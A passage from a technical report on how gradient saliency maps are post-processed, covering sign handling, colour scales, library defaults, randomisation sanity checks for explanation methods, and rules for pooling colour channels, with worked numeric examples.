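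Discarding the sign of the gradients can remove information about the class, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the gradients at three positions in one internal channel are 5, −4 and −4 for "cat", and 5, 1 and −2 for "dog". The signed sums are −3 and 4, so the channel is evidence against "cat" and for "dog". If a method adds only the positive gradients, it gets 5 and 6, and the channel looks almost equally important for both classes. Taking absolute values before adding, which was treated as the same mistake in the 2020 experiments, gives 13 and 8 and makes the channel look more important for "cat".

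If the method instead adds first and filters afterwards, the results are 0 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so the classes still differ. Grad-CAM works in this order, and it stayed sensitive to the class in the 2020 experiments. The finding is therefore no objection to hiding the negative part of a finished map. It applies more directly to filtering before merging the colour channels. Pixel A, with gradients of 4 and −4, gets 4 if the filter comes first and 0 if the signed sum comes first. This is the same kind of harm, though it is probably much smaller with three channels than across many layers.

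Tests of filters applied at the end give mixed results. In Murphy and Shrestha's comparison, keeping only positive values hurt the plain gradient badly but helped integrated gradients on a vision transformer. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compared maps from image-and-text models with records of where people looked while they heard a sentence. Setting negative values to zero and scaling the rest to sum to 1 worked better than the alternatives that kept negative information. The task favours this choice because shares of looking time cannot be negative.

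Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, compared all three treatments on small logic puzzles, where they knew which inputs a correct answer required. They counted how often each method ranked a required input below an irrelevant one. Of 14 methods, seven did best with signed values, four with negative values set to zero, and three with absolute values. Integrated gradients did best with absolute values, while DeepLIFT, which Ancona and colleagues found to agree very closely with it, did best with negative values set to zero. This split between two such similar methods suggests that the best treatment depends on small differences. The puzzles also tested only whether an input was needed, which can be judged without the sign.

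### Colours for two signs

Showing both signs in one picture requires a diverging colour scale, which is easy to get wrong. Kovesi (2015) warns in *Good Colour Maps* that many plotting programs shift and stretch the data by default before applying the colours, which moves zero away from the neutral colour at the centre.

If a map's values run from −2 to 8, default stretching puts −2 at one end of the colour scale and 8 at the other, so the neutral colour falls on 3. A pixel with the value 0 then appears in a clear negative colour, and a pixel with the value 3 looks irrelevant. Stretching the two sides separately keeps zero neutral but gives −2 and 8 equally strong colours. Dividing every value by the largest magnitude, 8, and running the scale from −1 to 1 fixes both problems, because −2 becomes −0.25 and appears as a faint tint. Llorente and colleagues point out that on a grey scale, zero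 gradients appear at medium brightness and look moderately important.

The two end colours should also look equally strong. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, Kovesi puts a screen's pure red at 53 and its pure blue at 32. Blue therefore stands out more against white than red does at the same magnitude.

Readers also need a key, because there is no standard colour scheme. Ancona and colleagues use red for positive values and blue for negative ones, while Hesse and colleagues do the reverse. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) uses red for −1, white for zero and green for 1, as Captum does.

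Even a correct scale shows raw gradients poorly, because their sign often flips between neighbouring pixels. According to Kovesi, the eye resolves fine detail mainly through lightness and much less through hue. On a blue-white-red scale, small positive and negative values are about equally light, so details that straddle zero are hard to see. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) describes maps from several methods in which overlapping positive and negative values show up as purple, a colour that is not on the scale. Kovesi suggests a scale from blue through grey to yellow, which gets steadily lighter and so keeps detail near zero visible. Separate maps for positive and negative values avoid the problem, but the reader then has to compare two pictures.

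## The view that the choice depends on the purpose and must be reported

A doctor who wants to know whether a classifier reacts to a hair doesn't need the signs of the gradients, but a researcher studying whether the model encodes the absence of a feature does. Supporters of the purpose view conclude that neither signed nor unsigned maps should be the standard, and that people should choose post-processing steps to suit their purpose and report what they chose.

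### FullGrad and its post-processing function

A mathematical argument for this view comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Besides its weights, a network has biases, constants that its neurons add to their weighted inputs. Gradient times input leaves out their effect. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, they proved that the class score splits exactly into two sums:

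S = Σ (input value × its gradient) + Σ (bias × its gradient)

Suppose a network with a single input x computes the score S = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 4. At x = 2 the score is 13. The gradient with respect to x is 6, so the input contributes 6 × 2 = 12. The bias of −1 has a gradient of 3 and contributes −3, while the bias of 4 has a gradient of 1 and contributes 4. The three contributions add up to the score of 13.

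In an image network, each internal channel has its own grid of bias terms, which a person can view as a small picture. The FullGrad map adds all these pictures to the gradient-times-input map, after a post-processing function ψ (the Greek letter psi) has changed each one:

FullGrad map = ψ(gradient × input) + Σ ψ(bias terms of a channel), over all channels in all layers

Srinivas and Fleuret's ψ takes absolute values, rescales the result to the range 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Without ψ, all the values would add up to the class score. In the one-input example, taking absolute values alone turns 13 into 19. Rescaling each channel separately also means that a channel whose largest value is 0.01 counts as much as one whose largest value is 10. Srinivas and Fleuret kept this ψ because it gave the sharpest maps.

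### Why one map cannot have every property

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that a saliency map cannot, in general, satisfy two reasonable demands at once. The first, weak dependence, applies to networks that are linear within separate regions of the input space, such as ReLU networks. Within each region, the map should depend only on the weights and constant of the linear function, not on the exact input. The second, a loose form of completeness, is that the score, or the difference in score from a reference, should be computable from the map and the input.

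The proof is a counting argument. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and one constant, but a map has only D values, so some functions that give different scores must share a map. If the constant 4 in the example above became 400, the gradient at x = 2 would still be 6, but the score would be 409 instead of 13. The argument excludes contrived encodings that hide two numbers in the digits of one, which would be useless as pictures. The conflict disappears in special cases, such as a network without biases.

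Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but the paper shows that this has a drawback. Suppose the score is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the method attributes 10 to x₁ and 6 to x₂ at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The same linear function applies at both points and is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet x₂ gets the larger attribution at the second point because part of the path from the reference crosses the other region.

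Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that any choice of ψ favours some properties over others. The proof supports this for the two properties it covers. It doesn't rule out a best percentile or a best way to merge colour channels, so for choices like these the argument has to rest on experiments.

### The same method with and without absolute values

Their ψ did well on two removal tests. In the first, on ImageNet, they blacked out the pixels ranked lowest by each map and measured how much the network's output changed. They chose the lowest-ranked pixels because black patches create artificial edges. When they had blacked out the top-ranked pixels instead, these edges disturbed the network so much that several methods changed the output about as much as random deletion did. Removing FullGrad's lowest-ranked pixels changed the output least, which is the best result on this test. FullGrad also did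 best when they removed the top-ranked pixels from the small photographs in CIFAR-100 and retrained the network.

A third task requires signed saliency values. The experimenter tries to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that count for 8 and against 3, and measures how far the odds shift. In a supplement, Srinivas and Fleuret used MNIST digits to compare two versions of FullGrad that differ only in whether ψ takes absolute values.

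| Test on MNIST | FullGrad, absolute | FullGrad, signed | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning 8 into 3 (higher is better) | 8.26 | 12.93 | 11.92 | 10.81 |
| Deleting the lowest 50% (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Deleting the lowest 70% (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| Deleting the lowest 90% (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

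The signed version did better on the first test and worse on the other three. The first result is less certain because the reported spread around each average was between 18 and 21, far more than the gap between the versions. The deletion test's result is partly due to its design. The test deletes the lowest values first, and in a signed map these are the most negative ones, so it removes strong counter-evidence as if it were unimportant.

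Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing ψ by the evaluation metrics that matter most for the application, and defining those metrics with experts in the field. Their results suggest that even this does not settle the choice, because results on the same metric can vary with the data. In the deletion test, taking absolute values without rescaling each picture gave much better results on MNIST, but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100.

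### The picture as part of the explanation

People usually act on the picture of a saliency map rather than the numbers behind it. For this reason, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, treat the visualization as a core part of the explanation. They write that a person may find a map hard to understand because the model reasons differently from the person, the saliency method distorts what the model does, or the picture distorts the method's numbers. Someone who sees only the picture has little chance of knowing which of these is the cause.

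Sundararajan and colleagues want a pixel with twice the value to look twice as bright. They also want most of the map's total to be visible, the highlighted shapes to be clear and the original image to remain recognisable underneath. These aims conflict. For example, capping makes more of the total visible but breaks the proportion between value and brightness. Removing isolated specks makes a map easier to read, but a network may rely on a texture that looks like specks, so Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a separate control for this kind of cleaning.

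They propose showing experts both positive and negative values first, and hiding the negative ones only if these turn out to be mostly redundant. Negative values often lie next to positive ones along the same edge, where they add only clutter, but sometimes a whole feature counts against the prediction. It is hard to know beforehand which case applies.

They also want every map to be labeled with the class, the prediction score and the meaning of the signs, and one of their sample figures shows the visualization settings next to the image. They want users to be able to change the settings, for instance with a slider, because in their own study ophthalmologists' preferences between maps shifted with the display settings even though the underlying numbers were the same.

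The paper leaves out text models on the grounds that a reader can simply see one number per word. But with gradient methods, someone must first combine the gradients for hundreds of embedding coordinates to get that number.

### What libraries do by default

Often nobody makes a deliberate choice, because the software applies a default. The table compares the defaults in Captum and PAIR's library with those in two other explanation libraries, documented in Zennit's *Visualizing Results* and TruLens' *Visualization Methods*. It also covers a commercial service, documented in Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification*, and Quantus, an open-source library that scores explanation methods.

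| Library and function | Signs by default | Other defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, plain gradient | Absolute value of each channel | Keeps channels separate |
| Captum, drawing function | Absolute value after summing channels | Cap based on 2 per cent of the map's total; no colour bar |
| PAIR, grey-scale function | Absolute value before summing channels | Percentile cap; range 0 to 1 |
| Zennit, image function | Signs kept | Stretches each map from its own minimum to its own maximum |
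| TruLens, masking view | Positive values only | Blurs the map; cut-off at the 50th percentile |
| Google Cloud, integrated gradients | Positive values only, in green; pink for negative values if the user asks for them | Clipping percentiles that users can adjust |
| Quantus, pixel-flipping test | Signs kept | Divides by the largest value |
| Quantus, infidelity test | Signs kept | No rescaling |

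Some of these choices are hard to discover. Captum's drawing function sums the colour channels first, but this appears only in a source code comment, not in the description that users read. The colour bar is off by default, and switching it on doesn't reveal the size of the gradients, because it shows the rescaled values, which run from 0 to 1 for every absolute map.

PAIR's README gives no default percentile for clipping. histox, a library built on PAIR's code, clips at the 99th. The README also lists a SmoothGrad setting called "magnitude", which is on by default, but doesn't explain it. If the setting drops the sign before averaging, as its name suggests, it controls the step that made a large difference in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

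On signed maps, Zennit's default stretching causes the shifted zero that Kovesi warns about, unless the user sets the limits by hand.

The two Quantus tests have different defaults because their purposes call for different choices. Pixel flipping is a removal test, so dividing the map by its largest magnitude doesn't affect the result. The infidelity test compares the map's values with actual changes in the score, so rescaling would alter the result.

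The sign is a different matter. Quantus' documentation illustrates pixel flipping with a plain gradient map that consists of absolute values, and it switches the test's absolute-value option on, against the default. Quantus' ImageNet tutorial, by contrast, turns off the absolute values that Captum would return for the same method. The four pixels from the start of the report show how much can depend on this:

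- With absolute values before summing, as in the documentation's example, the pooled values are 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the test deletes A, B, C and D in that order.
- With signed sums and the test's default, the values are 0, 6, −5 and 1, and the order is B, D, A, C.
- With signed sums and the absolute-value option on, the order is B, C, D, A.

Pixel A goes first, third or last, depending on the choice. Quantus supports two software frameworks, and users of one of them, TensorFlow, may not have the choice, because the function that generates maps for TensorFlow models handles only normalised absolute values.

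Quantus' *User guidelines* list normalisation and the use of signed or unsigned maps among the settings that usually influence results significantly. They also warn that the library's versions of published tests may differ from the originals, partly because the original papers sometimes did not report such settings.

### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026. It covers the research question, such as the model and the score being explained, as well as the method and the evidence for the result. The second item, "feature definition, grouping, and display transform", includes the steps between the raw map and the picture.

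The checklist therefore covers post-processing only thinly. Authors must state whether values were clipped or aggregated, but the wording does not require them to give the percentile, the pooling rule or the order of the steps. The paper's own model answer for an image classifier gives the blur of the reference image and the number of integration steps, but its entry for the second item is only "pixel-level attribution", which is not enough for a reader to redraw the map.

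Their procedure for cases where two methods disagree has the same gap. Researchers first check that both methods explain the same score at the same level of detail, then compare the reference inputs and the approximation errors. If these all match, they report a real disagreement. Two maps could pass every check and still differ only because one tool summed the channels before taking absolute values and the other summed them after.

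Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Their reasoning about reference inputs carries over well to post-processing. They argue that it is not a failure for a map to change with the reference, since researchers use different references to answer different questions. It becomes a failure when researchers leave the reference unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

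A paper can fully report the standard recipe in one sentence: "We took the absolute value of each channel's gradient, summed the channels, capped each map at its own 99th percentile and divided by the cap."

### Choosing whatever looks best

Critics can object that letting researchers choose by purpose also lets them choose the most flattering picture. Four ways of handling signs, three pooling rules and three settings for the cap give up to 36 pictures from one gradient. A researcher who tries them all will probably find one that highlights the expected object, and can then describe a purpose that fits it.

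Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal can encourage confirmation bias. If designers tune a map until it highlights what an expert already considers important, they hide the cases in which the model's reasoning differs from the expert's, which are often the reason for making the map. The slider the researchers recommend has the same weakness, since a doctor could move it until the map agrees with the diagnosis.

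Choosing the post-processing function ψ by metric instead of by eye does not solve the problem, because a good score on the metric used to select ψ is no longer independent evidence for the method. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the ψ used for FullGrad's main results suits the removal tests on which FullGrad came first. The concern is greater when a comparison gives each method the pooling rule that suits it best.

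Supporters of the purpose view can reply that a fixed recipe still involves a choice, which whoever wrote the default makes for everyone. They can limit the abuse by disclosing the steps, so that others can repeat them and try different ones, and by fixing the choice before seeing the results. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest something similar when they write that, if all such methods involve trade-offs, researchers must specify these in advance for the benefit of domain experts. A team could, for example, choose its settings on one set of images and report results only on another.

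Disclosing the choice and fixing it in advance both have limits. Even with disclosure, a reader who has only the picture can't recover the signs from an absolute-value map or the differences between values above a cap. Publishing the raw map alongside the picture would solve that. Fixing the choice in advance works for a planned comparison of methods but less well for debugging, where a developer looks at maps because the question isn't clear yet. Trying several settings is reasonable there as long as the developer then tests any resulting hypothesis, for example by removing the suspicious feature and checking whether the prediction changes.

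## Whether absolute values hide changes in the model

Saliency maps are useful for debugging a network only if they change when the network does. If an untrained network produces much the same map as a trained one, the map can't show what the training achieved. In 2018, researchers disagreed over whether several popular methods have this defect, and much of the disagreement concerned the use of absolute values.

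### Replacing trained weights with random ones

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output layer towards the input. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. They did this with Inception v3 on photographs and with two small networks on MNIST digits, using 200 images from each dataset.

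They compared the maps by Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the values and looks only at their order. Rank the pixels in each map from lowest to highest, and let d be the difference between a pixel's two ranks. For n pixels without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The Spearman rank correlation between two saliency maps is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues chose this measure because they thought people use a saliency map mainly to see how it ranks the parts of an input.

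Taking absolute values before ranking can greatly change the rank correlation between two saliency maps. Suppose the trained network's map has the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 at four pixels, and the randomised network's map has 4, 3, −2 and −1. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, while the rank correlation of the signed values is 0.2.

On Inception v3, guided backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For integrated gradients and the plain gradient, the correlation fell at first but then held steady while they randomised the middle of the network. Gradient times input changed the most. The results on MNIST were similar. They concluded that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. They suspected that the maps mostly reflect simple features of the image, which a network's architecture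 picks out even when its weights are random.

### Signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They defended only integrated gradients, a method they had helped to design, and discussed only the MNIST results. They attributed the similarity between maps from trained and randomly initialized networks to dropping the signs and to counting pixels whose value is zero regardless of the network.

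With a black reference, integrated gradients assigns every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so two maps of the same digit share all those zeros. These pixels tie for last place in both maps when ranked by absolute value. Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of unrelated positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image. When half the entries were zero in both vectors, the correlation between them was above 0.8.

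A short calculation gives the same result. If a share z of the entries is zero in both vectors, the other entries are unrelated and tied entries get their average rank, then for long vectors

ρ = 3z / (1 + z + z²)

If two absolute-value maps share a fraction z of zero pixels and are otherwise unrelated, their expected Spearman rank correlation is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8. Two unrelated networks would thus score about 0.98 on a typical digit, where z is about 0.8. If the signs are kept, the zeros rank between the negative and positive values. When positive and negative values are equally common, the shared zeros add nothing to the correlation.

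Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the test on 50 randomly chosen MNIST images and varied how they compared the maps.

| Comparison of integrated gradients maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels, as in the original test | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |
| The image multiplied by two sets of random numbers, absolute values, only pixels that are not black | 0.424 |

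The correlation in the second row levels off near 0.4 instead of falling to zero because the method multiplies the gradients by the brightness of the image. Once the output layer is random, the gradients are effectively random too, but bright pixels still tend to get large values in both maps. This multiplication alone produces a correlation of 0.424 (last row; 99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437), so the map from the randomised network had kept only information about the image.

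Sundararajan and Taly also drew the maps with positive and negative values in separate colour channels. In the trained network's maps, whole strokes of a digit had one sign. After randomisation, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative and the strokes broke up. The sum of the values also shrank towards zero, which rescaling hides. They wrote that they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy, only that the test had not shown them to be untrustworthy, and that researchers still needed to find out how viewers interpret the difference.

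### The pictures still look alike

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues answered in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a longer paper that replaced their first. They reported the rank correlation both with and without absolute values, and added two measures of how similar two images are. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches by their average brightness, contrast and pattern, and the other compares the directions of edges.

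The new results were consistent with the reply's point about signs. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the maps stayed similar when their values were ranked by absolute value. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This held for photographs as well as digits, so black backgrounds can't be the whole explanation.

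But Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that people judge the maps by eye rather than by correlation. In the integrated gradients map of a photographed bird, the bird's shape was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. SSIM and the edge measure also remained high, even though the group computed both on signed maps. Keeping the signs therefore changes the rank correlation much more than the outlines a viewer sees. The group thought an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

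To explain this, they multiplied a fixed image by different sets of random numbers in place of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially for sparse images such as digits. The same effect follows mathematically for a linear model with random weights. Its gradient map is white noise, but integrated gradients multiplies the weights by the image and returns a noisy copy of it.

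The plain gradient has no such multiplier, and it passed the test, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation failed. However, the plain gradient can show edges even when the network is untrained. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, the set of active units changes, so the edge appears in the map.

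Sundararajan and Taly showed that the values of integrated gradients do depend on the trained weights, and that the correlation of nearly 1 came from the way the test handled those values. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a picture of the values can still look much the same after training is undone. The two findings are compatible, but the researchers disagreed about what counts as the explanation. Sundararajan moved closer to the other side a year later, when he and other colleagues called the visualization a core part of the explanation. Neither side tested whether people could tell maps of the trained model from maps made after its training was undone, so how badly viewers would be misled remains a matter of judgement.

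### The multiplier in images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later separated the effect of the multiplier from the effect of the sign in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They computed integrated gradients on Inception with and without multiplying by the difference between the input and the reference. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. Rank correlation fell close to zero after the first randomised layer in both versions. Removing the multiplier therefore does more than keeping the sign to make changes in the model visible in the map, but the values no longer add up to a difference in scores.

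Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences from film reviews. The maps lost their resemblance to the original after the first randomised layer, with or without the multiplier. The researchers attributed this to the lack of strong visible structure in embeddings, compared with images, and to their summing of signed values over the embedding coordinates, which let positive and negative values cancel. If the second reason is right, the good result for text depends partly on how they pooled the values, and dropping the signs before summing could give a worse result.

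### When the maps should stay similar

The test assumes that a map should change when the weights do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) questioned this for images with a single object. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so if a random network's map highlights the digit, it will look like the map of a trained network that correctly highlights the digit. That similarity is not evidence against the method.

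They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ from that of an untrained network. In one task, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete. In another, they put a digit and a geometric shape in the same image and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. In a third, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes.

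In the tasks with two objects, the maps from the trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from those of random networks. This held for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned, at least on tasks built to reveal it. But Yona and Greenfeld showed this mostly with example pictures, and they also concluded that a test both methods can pass may be too weak to show which is better. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly takes their result to mean that a method that fails on one combination of network and task is not necessarily insensitive to weights in general.

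*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to expect similar maps before and after randomisation. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the patch blank both before and after. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. A theorem in the paper considers two groups with the same number of units, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the large activations add a positive amount to a neuron's input through random weights, the small ones have at most about a 3 per cent chance of adding more.

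Randomising a network's weights flips the signs of contributions but leaves strong activations in roughly the same places, so a map of absolute values may look similar because the network has kept part of its behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that the mismatch between the randomisation test and the network is worst for absolute values, and that testers should use signed ones. Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, can keep a great deal of their behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

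### How the comparison affects the verdict

Binder and colleagues also found that noise does well on the test. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the fraction is close to zero, which the test counts as a large change. A method that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would get an almost perfect result. The same holds for rank correlation and squared error. The gradients of deep networks look a lot like noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its pass to noise instead of sensitivity to the weights.

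Their removal tests support the same conclusion. They blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although the first two do worse under randomisation. LRP passes the class score back from layer to layer and divides it among the inputs of each neuron. Binder and several of his co-authors had helped design LRP, so they had an interest in defending it, but the argument about noise does not depend on that.

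The choice of normalisation also affects squared error, but not rank correlation. The original test divided each map by its largest absolute value, which comes from a single, often extreme pixel and can vary a lot from map to map. Binder and colleagues instead divided by the square root of the average squared value, so that every map has the same typical distance from zero. They wrote that dividing by the maximum is suitable for showing a map to people but not for measuring the distance between two maps.

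They recommended using the test only to check whether the map changes at all when the weights do, not to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, applies the test only as a complementary diagnostic and refers to these objections. Sarpong and Commey call passing the test necessary but not sufficient.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. They listed absolute values among its flaws, because the sign can carry information about importance. In their first repair, they averaged the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. With less noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps looked much more similar before and after randomisation than in the original test, while the similarity for guided backpropagation barely changed. On VGG-16, another image classifier, the largest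 gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

Their other repair avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. They sorted the signed values of a map into bins and computed the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread over many bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy once all the weights are random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

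Guided backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient on this measure, reversing the 2018 finding. In some settings, however, a purely random map still scored higher than Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The maps from every real method changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test. This test alone therefore gives little reason to discard a method, but passing it is a very low bar for a map meant for debugging.

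The choice of similarity measure can decide whether a saliency map appears to change when the model is randomised. *qZACH-ViT* (July 2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own saliency map, and reports the cosine similarity between the maps from before and after full randomisation. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps are proportional. The score was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure of the randomisation test. But the rank correlation across image patches was negative, and the top 10 per cent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

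The cosine is high because the maps have no negative values. For two unrelated maps of normally distributed noise with an average of zero, the cosine is about 0. Taking absolute values raises it to 2/π, or about 0.64, because all the products become positive. The more uniform the unsigned maps are, the closer the cosine gets to 1. Rank correlation compares each rank with the average rank, so taking absolute values raises it only when the two maps share some structure, such as a black background or the image itself.

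Some researchers still use absolute values in the test. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does so because sign conventions may differ. That is a good reason when comparing two methods, but this test compares two maps made by the same method. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the maps was still 0.454 for the paper's own method on a vision transformer, the highest of any method tested on that model, and 0.341 for a version of LRP on VGG-16.

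The paper also measures how much the backward calculation itself changes. It treats the calculation as a set of routes from the output back to the input, each with a probability, and computes the distance between the routes in the trained and randomised networks. This distance rose sharply when the first layer was randomised and soon levelled off near the value for a completely random network. Images whose maps stayed similar after randomisation did not reliably have similar routes. The calculation had changed almost completely, but adding up the routes into one value per pixel and dropping the signs hid much of that change.

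## How colour channels are combined into one value per pixel

Combining the three gradients at each pixel into one value also loses detail. Samek, Binder and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that the red, green and blue gradients together give a direction in colour space along which the score rises or falls. Pooling replaces that direction with a single number. Smilkov and colleagues called converting channel values to a colour "surprisingly nuanced" and warned that it can greatly change the impression a map makes.

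### The rules

Write g_R, g_G and g_B for the gradients of the three channels at one pixel. Five rules are in use:

Largest absolute value: max( |g_R|, |g_G|, |g_B| )

Sum of absolute values: |g_R| + |g_G| + |g_B|

Euclidean norm: √( g_R² + g_G² + g_B² )

Signed sum: g_R + g_G + g_B

Signed sum with only positives kept: max( 0, g_R + g_G + g_B )

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the first rule for saliency maps in 2013 and gave no reason for preferring it. The second belongs to the standard recipe. Samek and colleagues wrote the first three as members of one family, the q-norms:

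( |g_R|^q + |g_G|^q + |g_B|^q )^(1/q)

The q-norm of a pixel's channel values is the sum of their absolute values when q = 1 and the Euclidean norm when q = 2. As q approaches infinity, it approaches the largest absolute value. Samek's group used q = 2 and q = ∞ for gradient maps. For LRP, which divides the class score among the inputs, they used the signed sum, because a pixel's three shares add up to its total. The last rule comes from a list of pooling rules in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, discussed below.

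### The change that each rule measures

Suppose someone changes the three values of one pixel by small amounts d_R, d_G and d_B. To first order, the score changes by

g_R d_R + g_G d_G + g_B d_B

The size of a change to a grey pixel is obvious, but a colour pixel has three numbers, so the size of a change depends on how we measure it. Each norm corresponds to one way of measuring it.

If no channel may change by more than e, the score rises most when every channel changes by the full e, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The increase is e times the sum of the absolute gradients. If the Euclidean length of the change, √(d_R² + d_G² + d_B²), is limited to e instead, the best change points along the gradient and raises the score by e times the gradient's Euclidean norm. If the total change, |d_R| + |d_G| + |d_B|, is limited to e, each unit of change has the most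 effect in the channel with the steepest gradient, so the best change alters only that channel and raises the score by e times its absolute gradient.

The signed sum gives the score's response to brightening all three channels by the same amount, rather than to the best change. Keeping only the positive sums restricts the map to pixels where this brightening would raise the score.

The table applies these limits to three of the pixels from the worked example, with e = 0.01.

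| Change to the pixel | Effect at A (4, −4, 0) | Effect at B (2, 2, 2) | Effect at C (0, 0, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best change of up to 0.01 in every channel | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Best change with a Euclidean length of 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Best change with a total of 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| All channels brighter by 0.01 | 0 | 0.060 | −0.050 |

A classifier that tells ripe tomatoes from green ones might respond as the network does at pixel A. More red and less green raises the score, while more light of every colour leaves it unchanged.

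The random-noise argument for the magnitude view also supports the Euclidean norm. If each of the three channels receives independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the score change is σ²(g_R² + g_G² + g_B²), which ranks pixels in the same order as the norm.

The sum of a pixel's absolute channel gradients is at least as large as the largest absolute gradient and at most three times as large. The three norms can therefore rank two pixels differently only if the pixels' largest absolute gradients are within a factor of three of each other. The signed sum can be zero however large the gradients are, because values such as 400 and −400 cancel. The norms can differ by much more in a network's inner layers, which can have 512 channels instead of three.

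### Changes that can really happen

The norms allow for any change of colour, including changes that could never occur in the data. For example, developers often copy a grey X-ray into all three channels to use it with a network built for photographs. Changing a pixel in the X-ray then changes all three channels equally, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to that pixel is the signed sum of the channel gradients. The signed sum is the right choice here because a norm would also count responses to colour shifts that no X-ray can contain.

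Every rule in the table also gives a somewhat different result if the preprocessing divides the three channels by different numbers, because equal changes to the network's inputs then correspond to unequal changes in the photograph.

Quellec, Charrière and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, derived a pooling rule from a restriction of this kind. They wanted to find signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and found that the usual gradient map also responded to things that were not lesions. Dust on the lens can resemble a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and changing one or two of its colour channels could make the resemblance closer. Changing the colour of healthy tissue beside a lesion could make the lesion look bigger. So they allowed only changes that multiply all three channels by the same factor, which keeps the hue. Differentiating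 with respect to that factor gives

| x_R g_R + x_G g_G + x_B g_B |

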